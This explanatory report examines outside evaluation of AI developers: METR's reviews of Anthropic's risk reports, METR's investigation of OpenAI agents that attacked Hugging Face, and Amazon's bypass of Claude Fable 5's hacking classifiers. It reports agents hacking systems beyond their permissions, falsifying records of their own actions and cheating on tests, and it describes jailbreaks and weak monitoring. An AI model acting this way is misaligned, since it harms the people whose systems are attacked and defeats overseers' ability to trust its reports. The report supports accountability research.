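Developers increasingly claim that a risk is low rather than that a failure is impossible, and one bad example doesn't refute a claim about probability. Popper proposed that scientists deal with this problem by agreeing to treat extremely improbable results as refutations. But for a claim such as "catastrophe is unlikely", that result would be the catastrophe itself, and nobody wants to wait for it. An outsider has to check the developer's evidence and reasoning instead, which takes much more access than a jailbreak does.

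### Testing your own product

A company's commercial reasons to launch early can also affect its own testers. They may stop looking once the results seem good enough, or spend longer trying to explain away a bad result than questioning a good one. They also tend to share assumptions with the colleagues who built the safeguards, so they may miss the same attacks.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that a company's staff and contractors can't replace independent third parties. Outsiders can bring more people and more kinds of expertise, and they don't need the company's approval to call something a flaw. The paper compares AI with software security, where outsiders have established ways to report what they find, and concludes that AI is far behind. It adds that a flaw in one company's model may also affect other companies' models, so a report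 shared with only one developer can leave the others exposed.

But insiders have the logs, know how the model was trained and can fix what they find. They also have a selfish reason to look hard, since a failure does the company much less harm if they find it before launch than if the press reports it afterwards. OpenAI's own staff found the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the public loses when the only testers are insiders. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a serious flaw. A tester finds the flaw, if it exists, with probability *d*, and tells the public about it with probability *q*. If the public hears nothing, the chance that the tested model had the flaw is

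(1 − *dq*) / (2 − *dq*)

| Tester | *d* | *q* | Chance of a flaw, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and free to publish | 0.8 | 1 | 17% |
| Thorough, but publishes half of what it finds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Less access, but free to publish | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Half-hearted, but free to publish | 0.2 | 1 | 44% |

An outsider who catches half of all flaws and publishes them all gives the public slightly more reassurance than an insider who catches four in five but publishes only half of those. The insider may still protect users better by fixing flaws without publishing them, but the public can't tell whether an unpublished flaw was fixed or ignored.

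### What METR added at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe. On misalignment, Anthropic argued among other things that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so far from an independent reviewer.

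METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July had been low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

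So METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and how long it holds depends on the reason. Good safeguards might also protect people from next year's model, but the limited capabilities of today's model won't. Anthropic released two new generations of models between July and mid-November.

The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version couldn't have discovered this.

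METR's November work was about a different danger, that AI would speed up AI research faster than anyone could manage. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

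Both descriptions of 1.97 are true. The choice between them matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, and a reader who sees "not yet" will assume the threshold is still some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

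METR also made its own estimate, concluding in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to prove that Anthropic's August wording was wrong. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic told the public less about its own doubts than it told METR.

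METR doesn't always agree with Anthropic's conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR published its original review with an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public report.

Sometimes an outsider helps just by asking for records. Anthropic's July search of its hacking tests had turned up break-ins at three organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, which predated the others. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no further case as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it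 hadn't had to prepare records for METR.

### Who pays, and what else a company controls

A company usually pays the accountants who audit it, which gives them a reason to keep it happy. METR avoids this problem because it is funded by donations and took no payment for its work at Anthropic or OpenAI. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy. However, companies do give it access and let it use their models for free.

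But METR can't do this work without access, which the companies control. After a harsh report, METR might lose its next invitation, and perhaps other companies' invitations too, whereas an accountant might lose a fee. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight, but senators and journalists have since used the word "audit" for its work.

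Its terms have varied a good deal from one job to the next:

| | Anthropic, October review | Anthropic, November assessment | OpenAI, August investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "Relatively lightweight" | Eleven weeks | Six days on site |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal report only | Internal data and about 15 interviews | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and talks with nine researchers |
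| Company's power over the text | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information, except the basic terms |
| What the company removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Most direct quotations of the models' reasoning, and some technical details and numbers |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review, which it could have suppressed entirely. Yet it removed nothing then and a great deal in November, probably because the October reviewers had seen only one document and had less to reveal. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence but also gives the company more to hide, so readers can easily end up with a well-informed conclusion and very little evidence to check it against.

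Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, especially in a study of how quickly AI might get out of control, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's description of it.

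Even with eleven weeks, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's own secrecy rules make it easier for companies to trust it. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. This also means that fewer colleagues can tell them when they are wrong.

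### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail to judge them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research. They made three visits of about two days each, the first at the end of July and the others in August.

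The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what they had been told to do, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the models' behaviour. This was a fair question, but the answer was also convenient for OpenAI, because many of the test's tasks turned out to be impossible and the models had looked for ways to cheat.

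The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, how OpenAI had investigated it and whether the planned fixes were any good. It also left out how the models had learned to behave like this and whether the incident was part of a pattern. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably want to know these things first.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator writing to OpenAI's chief executive, cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week, which is close to what Wijk and colleagues describe. OpenAI said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Those dates make sense for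 a study of that attack, but the models had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Blumenthal also cited other researchers' discovery of nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

Within those limits, OpenAI shared more as the work went on. METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, asked for more, and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. To check how complete the set was, the team took 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those fifteen. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and agreed that the transcripts covered only about 30% of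 the activity.

OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which it had provided before. This time the team could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection. METR concluded that those agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, although parts of some transcripts were still missing. (One miss in 100 is also compatible with a true figure just above 95%, so "well over" is a best guess.)

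METR learned only during the extra visit that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions, in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the examples it found were small experiments. If OpenAI had held METR to the two days originally planned, the public report would have been wrong about something important, even though no one had lied or redacted anything.

Six days was still very little time. If three people each worked twelve hours a day, they would have about ten minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. OpenAI provided the computing time free, and METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth.

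Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed Sol lying. The investigators were free to distrust OpenAI's staff, but they had to rely on a model that had taken part in the incident, which is a stranger kind of dependence than a financial one.

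They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not query the research model that had made up the other 95% or so of the attackers. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

OpenAI commented on drafts four times. It limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text noted. But METR also changed the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't see changes of emphasis the way they can see marked redactions.

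Wijk and colleagues knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledged that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their findings. They also thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and considered the investigation an excellent precedent. This praise is probably sincere, but it would be stronger evidence if it came from evaluators who did not hope to be invited back.

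METR could at least speak publicly afterwards. Its president, Chris Painter, presented evidence on the incident to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager.

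OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They answered on 8 October with a four-page letter, and each gave a separate account online. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, collected these accounts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
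- Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter says that he was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

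The three also denied leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra to The Information, a technology news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access.

OpenAI responded the next day. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

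Both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something he shouldn't, and his dismissal would then be over both sensitive information, as OpenAI said, and METR, as he said. The public statements don't show whether this happened or whether the company used a minor breach as an excuse to get rid of someone who had become inconvenient.

The facts needed to settle this aren't public. OpenAI hasn't said which information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It isn't clear whether METR received anything OpenAI hadn't meant to share, or whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs. It's also unclear whether the three cases are related, since the reasons Korbak and Wang say they were given have little in common. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, but it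 could show the evidence in confidence to someone both sides trust.

### Do developers treat evaluators as adversaries?

The dismissals are the most dramatic evidence for this charge, but they are weak evidence as long as outsiders don't know the reason for them. Anthropic's decision to leave AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 is also some evidence, although a company can have other reasons for leaving out a tester. The restrictions on METR's work are better documented, and a company that lets investigators study an incident but not its own handling of it is protecting itself.

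Much of the evidence suggests that companies cooperate with outside testers rather than treat them as adversaries. OpenAI invited METR in during its own investigation, asked it back twice and let it use a version of Sol without the usual filters on hacking, which METR called crucial for its work. When METR showed that the data were incomplete, OpenAI checked, agreed and supplied more. Anthropic gave METR a more revealing report than it gave the public, and then allowed METR to say publicly that the published one was less candid. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the models of four companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what the text notes.

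METR is more a guest of the AI companies than an adversary. They have mostly treated it well, but they decide when it investigates, what it can access and what it may disclose afterwards. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral party with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The NTSB also depends on manufacturers' engineers to help it understand the wreckage, but Boeing can't edit the agency's findings or decide which week of a plane's history the agency may examine.

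The dismissals may affect outside testing whichever side is right, because METR learned much of what it knows about OpenAI's data by asking the people who worked with it. The three wrote that current employees had become "afraid to speak". Nobody has measured this, but fear would be a natural reaction to seeing METR's main contact walked out of the building for reasons the company won't explain. If OpenAI wants its staff to keep answering METR's questions, it could tell them in writing what they may share. That would take little effort and wouldn't require discussing the three cases.

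## What happened when an outside tester got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards?

In June 2026, people who worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The model was already on public sale, so they didn't need an invitation to test it. Anthropic could not set their terms or edit their findings, and within days word of their report had reached the US Treasury secretary.

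### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside the restricted version, Mythos 5. It had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public since April because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic considered Fable fit for general sale because of a new set of classifiers. When they detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

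Anthropic's own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations had attacked these safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another partner tried harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of the requests. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this at launch and warned that it probably couldn't rule such jailbreaks out. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

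Amazon's researchers then found a way to get Fable to do security work that its classifiers should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call he had scheduled with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called officials that evening or the next morning.

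On Friday evening Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

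### The argument over the order

Anthropic responded the same night. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It didn't think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

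David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks thought this put a consumer product ahead of safety. He pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for rules treating Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could not reasonably dismiss a flaw in the safeguards around Mythos as unimportant.

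That is a good argument, because Anthropic had justified the release by the strength of the barrier. But when told to "fix it or withdraw it" on the Friday, Anthropic had little choice, because nobody could have trained and tested a new filter in an afternoon. Its new filter was ready by the end of the month. Anthropic might have started sooner, but as Kahn noted in Fortune, it isn't clear when Amazon first told the company what it had found. If Amazon began testing after the launch, Anthropic had at most three days' notice.

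Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic. On 14 June, 54 of them sent an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, lists Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, among the signatories. The signatories asked the government to lift the order and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. They argued that finding insecure code is a basic function of any coding assistant and that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers. About 100 people had signed by the next day.

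Unlike most of them, Katie Moussouris had read Amazon's report. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of flaws, and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, without paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quoted. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and that this was "not a guardrail bypass". She also predicted that Anthropic couldn't fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

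Moussouris is the best outside witness, though Anthropic chose her and she had campaigned against broad export controls for years. The signatories are authoritative on what defenders need and what other models do, but less so on what Amazon found.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down when asked. Neither side much liked this position. He argued that a government claiming an emergency deserves some deference, and that people can examine its reasons afterwards. Deferring seems sensible for a hosted model, which the developer can easily restore, but less so if the emergency lasts for weeks and the government won't put its evidence in writing.

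### The return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Press reports said that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the answer might be an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy". Engineers would struggle to turn that into a test for a model.

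The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is for one known technique and doesn't measure how well the filter blocks variations on it. Even for that technique, if one attempt in 100 gets through and the attempts are independent, someone who makes about 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Anthropic partly addresses this by keeping Fable's traffic for 30 days so that it can spot people who try repeatedly.

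Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it gave no figure, so readers can't judge whether the fix was worth it. Moussouris had been wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but she was right that blocking it would also affect harmless requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that defensive work now went to a weaker model and that every American developer was under pressure to make its filters oversensitive too.

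### Facts and rumours

The main events are well established, but much of what people repeated about them rests on unnamed officials or a post on X.

| Claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers bypassed a safeguard | Anthropic's account of 30 June | Confirmed by Anthropic; Amazon won't discuss it |
| The government restricted both models | Anthropic, a US official and the order itself | Confirmed |
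| Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes | A source at Anthropic | Disputed; an official said they had begged "for hours" |
| Amodei refused to fix the flaw | Sacks, on X | Anthropic did resist withdrawing the model; the rest is unconfirmed |
| A China-linked group had got into Mythos | One unnamed source | Unconfirmed |
| Someone else fully jailbroke Fable | Social media | Unconfirmed |

The last claim spread widely. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier stated in one line that someone had bypassed the ban on cyberattacks "within days", and a commenter credited a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also mentions a second researcher's claim, but reports that experts said nobody had shown the dangerous abilities officials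 feared. Even a genuine screenshot of a model answering a forbidden question proves only that it answered that question. Anthropic said on 30 June that it knew of no universal jailbreak.

The suspected Chinese access matters more, because it would change what the order was for. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that this suspicion was part of the reason for the order. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised it when they discussed the jailbreak. But the order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the hacking help that Fable's classifiers block, so a hole in those classifiers was a poor reason to restrict Mythos. Herrera and Nolan add, citing The Washington Post, that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and that Anthropic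 had damaged trust by giving Mythos to about 50 more organisations than officials had approved. Amazon's report may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and Sacks both used the word "jailbreak", but they disagreed about how much harm this one made possible. Anthropic now distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of such behaviours.

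A universal jailbreak leaves an attacker with less work than a narrow one. Breaking into a company takes several steps, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving from one machine to the next. Someone with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step and then need a new jailbreak, or another tool, for each of the others, while someone with a universal jailbreak can have the model do every step.

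Minor jailbreaks exist because classifiers can't perfectly identify dangerous requests, so Anthropic also blocks many that are probably harmless. For Fable, it made this safety margin wider than ever. A wider margin makes the dangerous material harder to reach, but it also means that more harmless requests count as a "jailbreak" if the model answers them. Opus 4.8 would have done some of the same work, and no one would have called it a failure.

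Anthropic classifies Amazon's bypass as minor. Its best evidence is that an attacker could have got the same results from other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the company's small Haiku 4.5 model.

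One weakness in the evidence is that Anthropic mentioned only that Fable had found flaws in its 12 June statement, and didn't acknowledge the exploit code until 30 June. Defenders also write such code to check that a repair works, but it was the part of the report most likely to alarm an official, and omitting it made the finding seem less serious than it was.

The comparison also used easy material. By Moussouris's account, the researchers had worked with publicly known flaws and others they had planted themselves. If weak models can find every flaw in a test, testers can't learn from it whether the bypass also gives access to a stronger model's special skills. To find out, they would have to try the same bypass on problems that only Mythos can solve. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such skills, but the tests it describes don't establish this.

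In a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. Under the last two, a simple jailbreak is worse than a complicated one. Yet in June, Anthropic had tried to reassure officials by telling them that Amazon's technique was relatively simple, which they could reasonably have taken as a reason to act quickly.

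A lot depends on how the four scores are combined, which the June proposal leaves open. Here are two imaginary jailbreaks with invented marks out of 10:

| Criterion | Easy trick that unlocks nothing new | Universal jailbreak that takes experts weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | 0 | 9 |
| Range of attacks | 1 | 9 |
| Ease of use | 8 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 8 | 1 |
| Marks added | 17 | 21 |
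| Marks multiplied | 0 | 162 |

Adding the marks makes the two look almost equally serious. Multiplying them gives the trick a score of zero, which is better because it doesn't matter how many people can use a technique that gives them nothing. But multiplying also makes the first mark decisive, and the developer is usually best placed to measure it. Somebody else should probably check that mark, and CAISI could. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

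### What the testing had missed

Red-teamers spent thousands of hours looking mainly for universal jailbreaks and help with serious attacks, and Amazon found neither in its few days of work. So Amazon's result doesn't show that the red-teaming failed. Anthropic had predicted at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks. It reported hours of testing rather than the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate even the 3/*n* bound.

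AISI's result is more worrying than Amazon's. AISI's testers had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short time, and Anthropic released the model without reporting that they had been given longer to finish. On 12 June, Anthropic correctly stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, but it left out AISI's progress. If officials wanted a reason to delay Fable, AISI's result was a better one than Amazon's report, and it was public on launch day.

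The US government had also taken part in the testing, but it and Anthropic seem not to have agreed beforehand on what findings would justify withdrawing the model. They had to argue about it on a Friday afternoon with the model already in use, and more red-teaming would not have prevented that argument.

### Will people still report what they find?

Amazon told the developer first and published nothing, and as a result everyone lost the model for nearly three weeks. An engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some Amazon employees joked that the company had "snitched", while others were sorry never to have used Fable. A researcher who depends on a model for work might now keep quiet about a minor bypass, while a competitor might report one directly to Washington. Nobody has shown that any of the five unnamed companies did this, but future rivals can now get the idea from the order.

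Reviewers may also have become more cautious. Kahn cites an Axios report, based on an unnamed source, that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris may have helped bring on the order because officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". If that is true, an expert who gives an honest opinion of a security report can hurt the company that asked for it. Companies would then have a reason to choose reviewers for their politics, or not to show such reports to anyone.

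This is still a prediction, since nobody has published figures on whether reports fell after June. Anthropic has made reporting easier by opening a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, where researchers can submit hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable. It also promised to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock and to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. Some researchers will be glad that officials hear about serious flaws, but those who remember June may want to know how the government will respond to a minor flaw before they report one.

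## What protects outside researchers, and what do they owe in return?

Andy Jassy could take Amazon's finding to Anthropic, and then to the Treasury secretary, without fear of losing his Claude account. Most outside testers don't have that standing. If a graduate student finds a bypass, the developer can close the student's account, and the student may not have a lawyer and has no agreement of the kind METR negotiates. The student has to rely on a few laws, most of which predate chatbots, and on developers' own promises.

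### What a tester risks

The most likely penalty for a researcher who bypasses a model's safeguards is losing their account. Users of a hosted model have to accept its terms of service, which usually forbid bypassing the safeguards, and the developer can enforce those terms without going to court. A researcher who loses access also can't continue any other work that depends on the model.

Bans are common, but nobody knows how many affect researchers. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about one for every 30 appeals. Most of these accounts probably had nothing to do with research, but the figures don't count researchers separately. If even one ban in a thousand affected a researcher, 1,450 researchers were banned in those six months.

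A developer can also sue for breach of contract. The image company Midjourney gave users an unusually plain warning in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and it cost the company money, Midjourney would "come find You and collect that money from You".

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. Violators can be prosecuted or sued privately. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By that reasoning, a customer who types a forbidden question into a chatbot probably hasn't committed a crime merely by breaking the provider's terms. But the Court did not decide whether a contract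 can set the limits of access or only a technical barrier can.

A ban may worsen a researcher's legal position if they then open a second account. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company called Power Ventures had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to enter Facebook's systems after Facebook had told it to stop.

Since 2022, the Department of Justice has had a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy protects researchers only from federal prosecutors, not from company lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also covers only security research, and someone who tests whether a model gives worse medical advice to women isn't clearly doing that.

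### The copyright ruling of 2024

Copyright law is a less obvious danger. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. Software is also copyrighted, so researchers worried that a developer might claim that its safeguards are such a lock and that a jailbreak bypasses it.

The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions from Section 1201 every three years, on the Copyright Office's advice. Researchers petitioned for one that would cover tests of AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in support of protecting such research, but the Librarian denied the petition in October 2024.

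Although the Copyright Office refused the exemption, its reasoning helps researchers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office concluded that three common techniques don't violate Section 1201 on their own, so researchers don't need an exemption to use jailbreak prompts, open a new account after a ban, or get round limits on how quickly a user can send requests. If a developer threatens a researcher under Section 1201 for doing any of these, the researcher can now cite the Office's opinion.

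An opinion is weaker than an exemption, though, because a court could disagree with it. It also doesn't change other laws, so opening a new account after a ban may be fine under copyright law but still risky under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher who has to break encryption to study bias is probably still violating Section 1201, while one who does so to study security may fall under an existing exemption. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

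### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues, many of whom had tested models themselves, asked developers to offer one. They published the paper with an open letter that more than 350 people signed.

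"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts during research in the public interest, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had been showing with Gary Marcus that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. It gave him no warning, explanation or refund, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

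The paper withholds the details of most other cases to protect the people involved, and it gives no total. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly talked to people who went ahead with their research, so they missed people the terms had scared off. Their evidence shows that suspensions happened at four companies, but not how often, or how much research never took place. They noticed that testers preferred Meta's Llama models, partly because someone who has downloaded the weights has no account to lose. OpenAI often enforced its terms loosely, which helped researchers, but they can't rely on that because enforcement could change.

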